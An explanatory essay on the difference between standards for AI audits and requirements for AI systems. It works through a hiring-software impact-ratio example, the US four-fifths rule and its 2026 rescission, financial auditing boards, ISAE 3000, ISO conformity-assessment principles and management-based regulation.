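# Standards for AI Audits and Standards for AI Systems: The Difference and the Case for Each

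## The two kinds of standard, and how both differ from law

An AI audit is an independent assessment of an AI system, or of the organisation that builds or uses it, against stated expectations. Its purpose is to let others hold someone accountable for what the auditor finds. Employers, hospitals, banks and police forces use AI systems in decisions about people, and many researchers and legislators want audits as a check on those systems.

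Someone who calls for "AI standards" may mean either of two main kinds of rule. An audit standard sets out who may do an audit, what auditors may see, how they test and what they must report. A system requirement sets out what the AI system itself must or must not do, or how well it must perform. People who work on AI policy disagree about which should come first.

### Audits, standards and regulations

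*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) describes an audit as a systematic, independent and evidence-based evaluation, usually of whether something complies with existing standards, regulations or ethical guidelines. One of its examples is the news organisation ProPublica's investigation of COMPAS, software that the US justice system used to predict whether a defendant would reoffend. ProPublica reported bias against defendants of colour. This was an external audit because ProPublica did not work for the developer. Companies also run internal audits with their own staff. These help developers find faults, but according to Verma and colleagues, outsiders do not see them as credible or independent, partly because companies rarely share the results.

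A standard is a written set of rules or guidelines that many parties can follow in the same way, such as the one that sets the dimensions of shipping containers. Nobody has to follow a standard merely because it exists. A regulation is a rule that a public authority makes under its legal powers, and whoever breaks it faces legal consequences.

*The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2025) applies these ideas to AI and argues for a standing board to look after audit standards. It defines AI standards as guidelines and best practices that set out "what AI systems must do" or how vendors must handle their models. AI audit standards cover how auditors should conduct AI audits. Industry groups, academic researchers or regulators may write either kind, so knowing who wrote a document doesn't settle which kind it is. Audits and standards inform good practice,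 while regulatory oversight determines what people must do by law and what happens if they don't. Standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) are not law, but Manheim and colleagues point out that contracts often stipulate them and that regulators often adopt or adapt them later.

Manheim and colleagues write in the paper's introduction that "auditing standards are not the same thing as standards for audits", but they never explain which phrase means what. This is confusing because "auditing standards" in accounting usually means rules on how to audit, which would make the two phrases synonyms. The most plausible reading is that "auditing standards" here means standards to audit *against*, which are demands on the AI system, while "standards for audits" means rules for the auditor.

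The paper's preprint gives this reading some support. In the abstract of *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards*, Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024) call creating "auditing standards" actively harmful, and in the introduction they make the same complaint about developing standards "for AI systems", apparently as a restatement. But they don't use the phrase consistently. Both the preprint and the 2025 version also describe a body with a mandate to produce "auditing standards" as essential, and there the phrase seems to mean rules for auditors. The preprint contains the puzzling sentence but not the definitions, which appear only in the 2025 version and are a much safer guide than the sentence.

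Manheim and colleagues argue that an audit need not set a test for the system to pass. Their best example comes from finance. An auditor may find that a firm's debts exceed its assets. The firm may be insolvent, but it has not failed the audit, because the audit's purpose was to establish the facts. Similarly, they argue that an auditor can determine whether a developer trained a model on copyrighted material and what the developer did to exclude it, but that regulators and the public should decide whether developers may train on such material.

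Manheim and colleagues do think a firm should be able to fail an audit in one respect. If it misrepresents facts to the auditor, the auditor should report that, even if the firm later corrects the record. This kind of failure doesn't depend on how well the system performs. Elsewhere in the paper, they don't fully separate audit standards from system standards. They want standard-setting groups to define tests that models must pass, with development or release halted otherwise, but such tests are system requirements no matter who writes them.

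### One hiring tool and three rules

Suppose an employer uses software to decide which applicants get an interview. In one year 100 men and 100 women apply, and the software selects 60 of the men and 42 of the women. The selection rates are 0.60 and 0.42. Dividing the lower rate by the higher gives the *impact ratio*:

0.42 ÷ 0.60 = 0.70

A woman's chance of an interview was 70% of a man's. Here are three rules that someone might write about this number.

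- "An independent auditor computes this ratio yearly from real data and publishes it." This is an audit standard. An audit that reports 0.70 satisfies it, and so would one that reports 0.30.
- "The ratio must be at least 0.80." This is a system requirement, and 0.80 is its pass mark, the result a system must reach to count as acceptable. The tool fails. With 60 men selected, it would have needed to select 48 women. The requirement is silent on who does the measuring, or whether anyone does.
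- "The employer must obtain the audit or pay a fine." This is law. It makes the audit compulsory and attaches no penalty to a low ratio.

Each rule can change while the wording of the other two stays fixed. If the pass mark drops to 0.65, the tool passes, but the auditor does the same calculations. If the legislature repeals the fine, auditors can still use the audit standard for clients who want an audit, and buyers can keep 0.80 as a target in purchasing contracts. The legislature could also fine employers for a ratio below 0.80 instead of for a missing audit, which would turn the system requirement into law. Or it could set no pass mark, as New York City did in its law on audits of hiring software.

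Changing the audit standard is less innocent than it looks. Suppose the 200 people applied for two different jobs, and a new version of the audit standard has the auditor compute the ratio for each job separately. The numbers might come out like this:

| | Men selected | Women selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 45 of 50 (90%) | 18 of 20 (90%) | 1.00 |
| Job B | 15 of 50 (30%) | 24 of 80 (30%) | 1.00 |
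| Both jobs together | 60 of 100 (60%) | 42 of 100 (42%) | 0.70 |

Within each job, the tool selects men and women at the same rate. The overall gap arises because most of the women applied for the job that takes fewer people. Measuring within each job instead of overall therefore turns a fail into a pass, even though the tool, the applicants and the 0.80 pass mark are unchanged. Different bodies can write and revise the two kinds of rule as separate texts, but their effects are linked, because a pass mark has no definite meaning until someone specifies how to measure.

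### Where the figure of 0.80 comes from

The pass mark in the example takes its number from the US "four-fifths rule", which is less strict than the example suggests. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits employment discrimination, which can include *adverse impact* (also called disparate impact), where a practice that looks neutral puts one group at a substantial disadvantage. In August 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII, adopted guidelines on hiring tests and other selection procedures jointly with the Civil Service Commission and the Departments of Labor and Justice. Under the four-fifths rule, as it appeared in the EEOC's regulations (EEOC, 2024), federal enforcement agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact.

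The figure is only evidence. In the EEOC's *Questions & Answers* on the guidelines, the agencies call it a "rule of thumb" which is "not intended as a legal definition" and say it does not resolve whether unlawful discrimination took place. It gives them a basis for a first inference and for requiring more information. An employer whose tool scored 0.70 would normally have had to produce a validity study, such as one showing that the tool's selections predict performance on the job. With adequate evidence, the employer could keep using the tool despite the ratio, which the system requirement in the example would not allow.

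The agencies also allowed exceptions to the four-fifths rule in both directions. In one illustration from the EEOC, an employer rejects everyone with an arrest record, which disqualifies 10% of Hispanic applicants and 4% of non-Hispanic white applicants. The selection rates are 90% and 96%, so the ratio is about 0.94, which is above four-fifths. The agencies would still find adverse impact, because the sample is very large and Hispanic applicants are two and a half times as likely to be disqualified. In another illustration, an employer selects three of 20 men and one of ten women. The ratio is 0.67, but the agencies would not act on it without more data, because four selections are too few to establish adverse impact. The gap in the hiring tool example above is unlikely to be due to chance. With 100 applicants in each group, a gap as large as 60 against 42 would occur only about 1% of the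 time if the tool favoured neither group.

In May 2023, the EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) explained how the same law might apply to software. It was a technical assistance document without the force of law, so it is also an example of a regulator publishing something other than regulation.

The four-fifths rule has since lost much of its official backing. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) concluded that the EEOC's regulations on validity studies were unlawful. The Justice Department said that the guidelines had pressured employers into racial discrimination. TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule* (2026) reports that the EEOC voted 2–1 on 8 December 2026 to rescind the selection standards, including the four-fifths rule. SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026) also reports that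 the EEOC approved a final rule. The government's regulatory agenda had projected an effective date in January 2027. According to the EEOC's summary, quoted in the National Law Review, the plan would not change how other agencies apply the guidelines. The Labor Department's copy, *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978), was still in the Code of Federal Regulations in June 2026.

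Title VII itself has not changed. TrustList reports that the statute still imposes liability for disparate impact, and the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that the June opinion leaves private and state-law claims in place. The EEOC has withdrawn its view of which values of the impact ratio deserve attention, but an auditor can compute the ratio in 2027 exactly as in 1978.

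### Organisational requirements and test methods

Many documents called AI standards are, strictly speaking, neither audit standards nor system requirements. Some contain organisational requirements, which are rules on what the developer or user of an AI system must do. Verma and colleagues list several from the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, including the Article 9 duty to establish a risk management system. Others set out test methods, which are procedures for measuring a property of a system. A test method does not by itself set an acceptable result. ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering* (2024), a technical specification on evaluating the quality of AI systems, is a nearly pure example. According to its introduction, it "does not state exact measurements and thresholds" because these vary from system to system.

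| Kind of rule | What it governs | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisational requirement | The conduct of the developer or user | Establish a risk management system (AI Act, Article 9, as listed by Verma and colleagues) | How well the system performs |
| Test method | How to measure a property of the system | Test a model on data about known groups to detect bias (ISO/IEC) | Which result is good enough |

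Organisational requirements fall within what Manheim and colleagues call AI standards, since their definition includes what vendors must do with their models. It still helps to separate them from system requirements, because an organisation can satisfy one and not the other. Manheim and colleagues would have auditors examine a company's risk register, which records the risks staff have raised and how the company addresses them. The employer in the example could enter "tool may disadvantage women" in its register, name a person responsible and review the entry every quarter. An auditor would find the register in good order even if the ratio were still 0.70.

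A test method can become part of either kind of standard. The division that produced 0.70 is a test method. It becomes part of an audit standard once auditors have to use it, and part of a system requirement once someone sets a pass mark for it. A developer can also run it privately, without any obligation to use it or a pass mark to meet.

Real documents mix the two kinds of standard, so it's safer to classify each clause than to go by the title. The ISO/IEC specification is mostly about evaluation, but it also recommends that an AI system have a mechanism for adapting to changes in the data it meets in use, which is advice about the system, and that the organisation allocate suitable resources to training the system, which is advice about the organisation. The 1978 hiring guidelines were just as mixed. The EEOC expected employers to keep records of selection by race and sex, which is an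 organisational requirement, and explained how to calculate the impact ratio in four steps, which is a test method. The four-fifths figure, which gets nearly all the attention, was a threshold and only one part of the guidelines, and the agencies declined to treat it as a pass mark.

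## How one audit uses both kinds: financial accounts and product certification

In every audit, the auditor checks evidence against a set of expectations, called *criteria*. System requirements, organisational requirements and laws can serve as criteria, and audit standards govern most of the other work in the audit. Suppose the employer in the hiring example asks an auditor whether its software reaches an impact ratio of 0.80. The audit has five steps.

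| Step | What the auditor does | Which rules apply |
|---|---|---|
| Choose criteria | Settles on "the impact ratio must be at least 0.80" | A system requirement supplies the criterion. An audit standard may set conditions that any criterion must meet. |
| Gather evidence | Obtains the year's applications and the software's decisions, and checks that no records are missing | Audit standard (access, independence, how much evidence is enough) |
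| Compare | Divides 42% by 60% and sets the result, 0.70, beside 0.80 | A test method for the division, the system requirement for the 0.80 |
| Conclude | Decides whether the evidence is strong enough to state that the tool falls short | Audit standard (how sure the auditor must be) |
| Report | Publishes the finding, the method and its limits | Audit standard (what the report must contain) |

The auditor needs the 0.80 figure only to judge whether 0.70 is acceptable. If there were no audit standard, the auditor could still report that the tool falls short, but readers couldn't tell whether the employer had handed over all its records or had picked an auditor with a stake in the result.

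### Financial accounts

For companies listed on US stock markets, the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), an independent non-profit, writes the accounting standards. These set out how companies draw up their accounts, including when a sale counts as revenue. A separate body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), writes the auditing standards, which cover how auditors examine those accounts. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of financial markets, oversees both bodies.

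The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US government agency, studied this arrangement as a possible model for AI. According to NTIA's *Financial Assurance* (2024), the SEC has treated the FASB's standards as authoritative since 1973. Congress created the PCAOB in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. The PCAOB also registers, inspects and disciplines audit firms. It revises its rules on its own timetable. Hagy's *PCAOB updates agenda after comment period* (2026) reports that it changed its plans for new standards this autumn after seeking public comment on them for the first time.

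The PCAOB's *AS 1000* (2024) sets out an auditor's general responsibilities. Auditors must be competent and independent of the company "both in fact and in appearance". They must not assume that the managers are honest or that they are dishonest. They must gather enough evidence for *reasonable assurance*, a high but not absolute level of confidence that the accounts contain no material misstatement, meaning no error or fraud large enough to matter to investors. An auditor who can't get that evidence must decline to give an opinion or withdraw. AS 1000 contains no accounting rules, but a footnote refers the auditor to the SEC's requirements, and the SEC recognises the FASB's accounting standards.

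Numbers make Manheim and colleagues' example of an insolvent firm clearer. Here are two imaginary companies that both owe more than they own.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Debts | $100 million | $100 million |
| Assets, correctly valued under the accounting rules | $80 million | $80 million |
| Assets as the company's accounts show them | $80 million | $130 million |
| Auditor's opinion on the accounts | Clean | Adverse |

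Company A's accounts show a shortfall of $20 million. Since they present its position fairly, the auditor can give an *unqualified*, or clean, opinion. If there is substantial doubt about whether Company A can stay in business, the auditor must add a paragraph to warn readers, but under the PCAOB's rules this paragraph does not change the opinion. Company B has the same shortfall, but its accounts show a surplus of $30 million. Its auditor cannot give a clean opinion unless the company corrects the accounts.

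Financial audits do have a pass mark, despite Company A's clean opinion, because Company B's accounts failed to reach it. Accounting rules set requirements for the accounts, but nobody sets a minimum level of wealth for the business. The example therefore supports a slightly narrower claim than Manheim and colleagues use it to make. Auditors can do useful work without a rule on how well a company or an AI system must perform, but financial auditors rely on thousands of pages of rules about what counts as a truthful description. The AI counterpart would be a rulebook on how developers must describe their systems, with fixed definitions for terms such as "error rate".

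Many listed companies also undergo an audit of their *internal control over financial reporting*, the checks by which a company catches errors in its own books. Here the auditor does judge the organisation, against a requirement with a pass mark. A company with accurate accounts can fail if its checks have a material weakness, since the accuracy may have been luck. NTIA's list of ideas drawn from public comments includes an AI version, in which companies would assess their controls over AI risk every year and auditors would attest to the assessment.

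### How easily people confuse the boards

Outside the United States, many countries use international rules, which also come from two boards.

| | Rules for the company's accounts | Rules for the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| US listed companies | FASB | PCAOB |
| International | International Accounting Standards Board (IASB) | International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) |

The acronyms IASB and IAASB differ by one letter, and people who write about AI audits mix up the boards. Manheim and colleagues refer to "audit boards like FASB" and credit the FASB and the IASB with requiring auditors to report material misrepresentations. But both boards write accounting standards, and the PCAOB and the IAASB write the rules on what auditors report.

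*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam et al., 2024) makes the opposite mistake. It credits the IAASB with the International Financial Reporting Standards, which are the IASB's accounting rules, and spells out GAAS, the usual abbreviation for generally accepted *auditing* standards, as "generally accepted accounting standards". NTIA describes the US boards correctly, but opens with a summary in which a standards body writes guidelines for auditors and a professional then evaluates the business "against those standards". The professional actually follows those guidelines while evaluating the business's accounts against the accounting rules.

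The slip matters for Manheim and colleagues because they offer the FASB as a precedent for the new institution they propose. A board modelled on the FASB would write rules for AI developers, whereas one modelled on the PCAOB would write rules for auditors and inspect their work, which fits the title of their paper much better. They most want to copy the FASB's practice of issuing guidance whenever a new accounting problem comes up, but either type of board could do that. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) choose the precedent that fits in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They want a "PCAOB-style" body to audit the auditors who examine the most capable AI systems, with the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation.

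### ISAE 3000 and suitable criteria

Most AI audits have nothing to do with accounts. Accountants have a general standard for such work in IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), which covers assurance engagements "other than audits or reviews of historical financial information". Shea Brown, who runs the AI audit firm BABL AI, argues that the AI field should adopt it and stop inventing its own rules on independence and reporting. Brown (2026), in *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, explains that the standard distinguishes five roles. In an audit of the hiring tool, they might fall out like this:

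- The *responsible party* is the employer, which answers for the tool.
- The *measurer or evaluator* is a data science firm that calculates the impact ratio.
- The *engaging party* is whoever commissions the audit, perhaps a regulator or the employer itself.
- The *practitioner* is the auditor.
- The *intended users* are the people who will rely on the report, such as the regulator and job applicants.

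One organisation can hold more than one role. If the data science firm calculates the ratio and the auditor checks its work, the audit is an *attestation engagement*. If the auditor calculates the ratio itself, the audit is a *direct engagement*. The auditor can also offer one of two levels of assurance. With reasonable assurance, the auditor gives a positive opinion, for example that the employer has stated the ratio correctly. With limited assurance, the auditor reports only whether it found anything to suggest that the ratio is wrong.

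Brundage and colleagues propose a finer, four-level scale for frontier AI. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, while at the highest they can rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues regard the first level as the best that anyone does today and the top two as not yet feasible. The levels measure confidence in the auditor's conclusion rather than safety, so an auditor could establish with the highest assurance that a system is dangerous.

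ISAE 3000 also requires that the criteria be *suitable*, meaning relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable (Brown; Lam and colleagues).

| Test | What it asks of a criterion | A criterion that would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | It helps readers with the decision they face | "The software is available 99% of the time", for readers worried about discrimination |
| Completeness | It leaves out nothing that could change their decision | An impact ratio for sex alone, if readers also care about race |
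| Reliability | Different auditors who apply it to the same facts get similar results | "The tool is fair" |
| Neutrality | It does not favour one answer | A ratio computed only for jobs where the vendor knows the tool does well |
| Understandability | Readers can tell what the result means | A bias score from a formula that the vendor keeps secret |

Even a requirement as specific as "the impact ratio must be at least 0.80" isn't reliable until someone adds a test method, as the earlier example with two jobs showed.

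ISAE 3000 requires suitable criteria but doesn't supply any. According to Brown, auditors may use established criteria, which come from recognised bodies and which the standard presumes to be suitable, or they may develop criteria for a particular engagement. Accounting rules are established criteria. Most criteria for AI systems are still developed for a particular engagement, so the auditor has to defend their suitability in each audit. The IAASB took the same approach with its newer standard on companies' sustainability reports. According to its *ISSA 5000 Sustainability Assurance Fact Sheet* (2025), auditors can use that standard with "any suitable reporting framework".

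Brown sells AI audits and stands to gain if the profession's existing framework prevails. But an auditor has little reason to publicize the gap in the criteria, and others describe it too. In Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier*, Robert Seamans, a professor at New York University, asks, "What's the definition against which we're testing things?" Danielle Supkis Cheek of the software company Caseware describes a "scope negotiation" in which the vendor of an AI system first considers its own risks, and this later helps determine the criteria for the examination. The company under audit therefore has some influence over what the auditor looks for. The tests of completeness and neutrality should limit that influence, but the auditor who applies them often works for the same company.

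Auditors can also take criteria from what the company has already promised. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors verify a developer's claims about safety and security, and also compare its systems and practices with its own policies, applicable regulations and the industry's best practices. If a developer claims that its model refuses 99% of requests for help with cyberattacks, an auditor can test the claim even if no standards body has set a refusal rate. But a developer can make an audit of its claims easier to pass by claiming less. Partly for this reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to set their own measures and criteria instead of just confirming the ones the company selected.

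The IAASB is still revising ISAE 3000. Its amendments on auditors' use of outside experts (IAASB, 2026) apply to engagements that begin on or after 15 December 2026. They will matter for AI because, as Brown observes, the firms with the best technical skills often lack training in assurance, and firms with that training often lack the technical skills.

### The criterion audit

Lam and colleagues adapt these ideas to algorithms in what they call a *criterion audit*. An independent outside auditor determines whether a system complies with a "normative framework", such as a law. The auditor breaks the framework into criteria, and the system must satisfy all of them to comply.

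Each criterion must be verifiable, meaning that the auditor can reach an unambiguous opinion on it from evidence obtainable during the audit. Otherwise two auditors could disagree about the same system without either having made a mistake, and readers could not compare their reports. "The employer takes bias seriously" is not verifiable. Lam and colleagues' governance criteria instead require that someone be accountable for risks of bias, that this person or group have clearly defined duties, and that there be evidence they carried them out. An auditor can check these by reading a committee's charter and interviewing its members.

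The procedure resembles the five steps of the hiring audit. The auditor first learns how the system works and what it is for. The company then submits documents for each criterion, and the auditor forms a preliminary view. Next, the auditor checks that the evidence is genuine, for instance by watching staff rerun a calculation. Finally, the auditor publishes a report stating whether the system met each criterion, and the system receives a certificate recording whether it passed or failed.

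Lam and colleagues wrote a set of criteria for New York City's law on hiring software and have used their framework in audits under that law. One criterion requires the company to disclose the impact ratios for all disfavoured groups but sets no minimum ratio. Lam and colleagues believe an audit should end in a determination such as pass or fail, so that readers can act on it, while Manheim and colleagues think an audit can succeed without the system having to pass anything. The disclosure criterion shows that the two positions are closer than they sound, because the company passes or fails on whether it has disclosed the ratios, and readers judge the ratios for themselves.

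The demand for verifiability will tend to push auditors towards checking paperwork, because it is much easier to verify that a risk assessment exists than that it is any good. Lam and colleagues try to prevent this by requiring that the assessment "demonstrate appropriate evaluation of relevant risks", but "appropriate" is itself ambiguous. They acknowledge that auditors will face grey areas with little training available.

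Their criteria also go beyond the law, which explicitly requires only an analysis of disparate impact. The auditors added organisational requirements on governance and risk assessment because they considered the statistics insufficient. One criterion, on statistical significance, refers to the 1978 hiring guidelines that the EEOC has voted to rescind. Auditors may have to replace that criterion, but they could keep the procedure as it is.

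### Product certification and the neutrality principle

*Conformity assessment* is the process of showing that a product, system or organisation meets stated requirements. Certification is the form of it in which an outside body checks and then issues a certificate. ISO and its partner, the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), have a guide for people who draft the documents involved, ISO/IEC 17007. The current edition, ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2026), begins its list of principles with the "separation of types of provisions". The final draft, ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2025), names three types:

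- requirements for the thing under assessment
- methods for a particular assessment activity, such as test methods
- rules for the assessment as a whole, including rules for the organisations that carry it out

These correspond closely to system and organisational requirements, test methods and audit standards. The first edition, ISO/IEC (2009), separated requirements for the thing being assessed from requirements for the assessment itself, so the distinction is much older than the debate over AI audits.

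The guide's second principle, neutrality, is that a standard must not favour one type of assessment over another. The manufacturer, the buyer and an independent body must all be able to apply it. ISO explains the principle in advice to standards writers, based on the ISO/IEC Directives, Part 2, the drafting rules for ISO and IEC standards. *European Standards and conformity assessment* sets out the same policy for the European Committee for Standardization (CEN).

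A committee might draft this clause for a standard on hiring software: "An independent laboratory shall confirm that the impact ratio is at least 0.80." Under the two principles, the committee would have to split it up. "The impact ratio shall be at least 0.80" can stay as a requirement. The formula for the ratio becomes a test method, which anyone can use. Rules on laboratories' competence and independence belong with the rules for assessment bodies. The product standard can't require a laboratory's involvement, but a regulator, a customer or the owner of a certification scheme can.

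This is convenient for regulators, who can use the same product standard while letting makers of low-risk products check themselves and requiring an outside body to check dangerous ones. But a standard for AI systems that follows these principles cannot by itself guarantee an independent audit, because a developer may test its own system against the standard and declare that it conforms. Anyone who also wants outside scrutiny has to obtain it separately, and in Europe that depends on how the law uses the standards.

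### ISO/IEC 42001 and ISO/IEC 42006

Two AI standards show this separation. ISO/IEC 42001, from late 2023, sets requirements for an organisation's AI management system, meaning its policies, responsibilities, risk processes and documentation rather than a piece of software. ISO/IEC 42006, from July 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that audit and certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001.

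The requirements for organisations therefore came about a year and a half before the AI-specific rules for certifiers. BSI, the UK's national standards body, had already certified businesses, including KPMG Australia, when it published the new standard for certifiers. BSI (2025) presented the publication as protection against a "wild west" of unchecked providers. BSI has a commercial interest in that claim, since it sells certificates itself and benefits from a rule that sets it apart from less careful competitors. Still, the sequence is a small example of what happens when requirements arrive before the rules for checking them. Companies could get certificates straight away, but buyers had less to go on in deciding which certificates to trust.

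Neither standard is a system requirement. A certified organisation can still use a hiring model with biased results, and Brown argues that an audit of its management system "will not catch that", which is a little too strong. If the organisation's own policy sets a minimum impact ratio of 0.80 and its staff ignore a result of 0.70, a competent auditor should notice that they aren't following the policy. But the organisation chose that minimum itself, and if it had chosen 0.60, the same result would have complied.

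## The case for setting requirements on AI systems first

Some people think that if companies can set themselves easy minimums, someone else has to set them before audits can do much good. They argue that an auditor can't reach a conclusion without agreed criteria, and that a requirement protects people while an audit only informs them. They also argue that developers need to know the requirements before they build, and that nobody can compare audits if each auditor chooses different criteria.

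### Audits without agreed criteria

In 2023 NTIA asked the public how to hold AI developers to account. *AI System Evaluations* (2024), part of the NTIA report that followed, says commenters disagreed about whether independent audits were possible before people had agreed on the criteria. It quotes the HR Policy Association, an employers' group, which wrote that "mature, auditable, and accepted standards" for evaluating bias and fairness did not yet exist. The association opposed any requirement for outside audits in employment. TechNet, a technology trade group, also called such mandates premature.

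BSA, which represents software companies, made the argument at greater length in *Enhancing AI Accountability* in October 2024. It concluded that governments should not mandate outside audits "before there are consensus-based, international standards against which to conduct an audit". It argued that standards supply the objective benchmarks that make evaluation results reliable and repeatable.

BSA says that rules on how to audit, oversight of auditors and enough qualified people are missing too, not just system requirements. In the meantime it favours impact assessments, which companies carry out themselves. Its argument therefore supports delaying audit mandates as much as it supports writing system standards first. BSA's members would have to pay for the audits, and BSA supports a standards process led by the private sector. If companies help to write the standards and can put off audits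 until those standards exist, they have little reason to hurry.

Some researchers also describe auditors as lacking an authoritative choice among existing standards. In interviews for *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure* (2024), one auditor described piecing together several standards to cover explainability, privacy and transparency, and several wanted regulators to do more to define best practice. The study's database of audit tools had 184 entries under standards, its largest category, including statements of principle and checklists. The legal scholars Mueller and Yoo (2025) also urge the quick development of AI standards in general, though they concede that standards are "not a cure-all".

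*A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of work on auditing whole AI systems, makes adherence to a standard or certification one of three conditions for an audit. By that definition, most of the work it reviewed was closer to evaluation than to formal auditing. This result is partly due to the definition itself, which excludes any examination done without a standard.

The argument holds only for some questions. An auditor needs a pass mark to call the hiring tool acceptable, but not to check that the employer reported the tool's impact ratio correctly. NTIA took roughly this view. It thought audits should at least be able to validate claims about a system's performance and limitations, and it recommended mandatory audits for high-risk systems despite the gaps in standards.

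### Protection, a known target and comparable results

If the auditor publishes the ratio of 0.70, the women the tool rejected still have no interviews, and the employer may keep using the tool. A binding minimum of 0.80 would require the employer to fix the tool or stop using it. The Cordell Institute, a research centre on medicine and law, told NTIA that "mere procedural tools will fail" to create trust without enforceable consumer and civil rights protections. The institute wanted strong law, whereas BSA wanted legislators to hold off.

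The EU's AI Act also starts with requirements. According to *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, the Act first sets essential requirements for high-risk systems, meaning those that could do significant harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The requirements cover matters such as data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity, and standards bodies then work out concrete ways to meet them. Conformity assessment comes last, before the product goes on sale. The United States regulates cars in a similar order. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) describes how federal standards cover safety and emissions, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration conducts audits to enforce them.

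Setting requirements on AI systems first also helps developers, if the standards arrive on time. Nobody can reconstruct events that a system never logged, and a developer who learns late that the training data must represent some group may have to retrain the model. The Joint Research Centre wants standards to cover a product's whole life from "initial inception", and to state what developers must observe both when they build a system and when someone assesses it. The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, attributes a compliance burden "heavier than expected" partly to late standards. According to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, its members called in March 2026 for fixed starting dates to ensure "predictability and legal certainty", though such dates do not specify what developers must achieve.

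One argument for setting requirements on AI systems first is that they would make audit results comparable. Suppose one hiring software vendor's auditor reports an impact ratio of 0.85, and another's reports that the software makes mistakes about men and women equally often. Both findings may be true, but an employer still can't tell which product treats women better. Tech Policy Press' *AI Audit Objects, Credentialing, and the Race-to-the-Bottom* points out that auditors might also examine different things, with some looking at a system's purpose and data, others at how the developer tested the model, and others at the company's management. Verma and colleagues want standardised metrics and toolkits in place of ad hoc ones.

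A free choice of audit criteria also invites abuse. Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu coined the term *audit-washing* for the use of weak audit criteria to misrepresent an AI system. The remedy could be a shared test method, which an audit standard can contain, rather than a system requirement. If every auditor calculated the impact ratio in the same way, employers could rank a tool with a ratio of 0.85 above one with 0.70 without anyone having decided that 0.80 is enough. The German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* recommends clear audit standards as a guard against audit-washing. Comparability is therefore the weakest of the four arguments for writing system requirements first, and protection is the strongest.

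### Outcome, design and management rules

"Requirements first" could mean several things, depending on what the requirements govern. In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) distinguish three types of rules by the stage of a firm's work at which they intervene. Performance-based rules govern outcomes, technology-based rules govern design, and management-based rules govern how the firm manages its work.

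| Kind of rule | Where it intervenes | Example for hiring software | Conditions that favour it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Results | The impact ratio must be at least 0.80 | The government can measure results cheaply |
| Design | Methods and technology | The software must not read applicants' names or photographs | Firms are alike and their technology is stable |
| Management | Planning | The vendor must look for sources of bias and plan how to deal with them | Results are hard to measure, and firms differ or change quickly |

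Outcome and design rules for hiring software are system requirements. Management rules are organisational requirements.

Coglianese and Lazer's main example of a management rule comes from food safety. US meat inspectors used to rely on sight and smell, which are poor ways to find microbes. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture began to require meat and poultry processors to analyse their own hazards. Each firm identifies the points in its process where it can control a hazard, sets a limit for each point, monitors it and corrects any breach. Government inspectors can review the plan and the records and take their own samples. The firm chooses the limits and methods because it knows its plant better than the government does.

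They also model when a firm will do this without further pressure. The firm first decides whether to pay for planning, at cost *C*. Once it has a plan, it learns *M*, the amount it would gain or lose by carrying it out. Without regulation, it plans only if the expected value of *M* is greater than *C*, and it acts on the plan only if *M* is positive.

Suppose a hiring vendor sees a 10% chance that a study of bias would reveal an improvement worth $1 million, and otherwise expects to gain nothing. The expected gain is $100,000. If the study costs $150,000, the vendor won't pay for it voluntarily. A rule that requires the study may be enough here, because the vendor will adopt any improvement that turns out to be profitable. Massachusetts has a similar law on toxic chemicals, which requires firms to plan reductions but doesn't require them to carry out the plans.

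Now suppose the study finds that removing the bias would cost $200,000 and earn the vendor nothing. The vendor won't carry out the plan unless it expects to lose more than $200,000 by ignoring it. A fine of $1 million with a 10% chance of detection isn't enough, since the expected penalty is only $100,000. Management rules work best when the firm's interests are close to the public's, but bias against rejected applicants may cost a vendor very little.

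An auditor can check compliance with planning, design or outcome rules, so the need for criteria doesn't by itself favour rules on AI systems over rules on companies. The argument from protection does, because a duty to plan guarantees no particular result, and developers have no common target if each firm chooses its own limits. The case for setting requirements first therefore depends on outcome rules, or on design rules that reliably produce the desired outcome.

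AI systems do many different jobs, their capabilities change within months, and the results of many of those jobs are hard to measure. Coglianese and Lazer would turn to management rules under these conditions, although they were not writing about AI. This is awkward for supporters of setting requirements on AI systems first. The same problem arises under the AI Act. The Joint Research Centre doubts that standards can prescribe accuracy measures and thresholds for every high-risk system. It would have standards govern how developers choose their own measures and thresholds and show that the choice is appropriate. That is stricter than letting a company pick any threshold, but it is closer to a management rule than to a fixed threshold such as "at least 0.80".

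### A requirement that is easy to state

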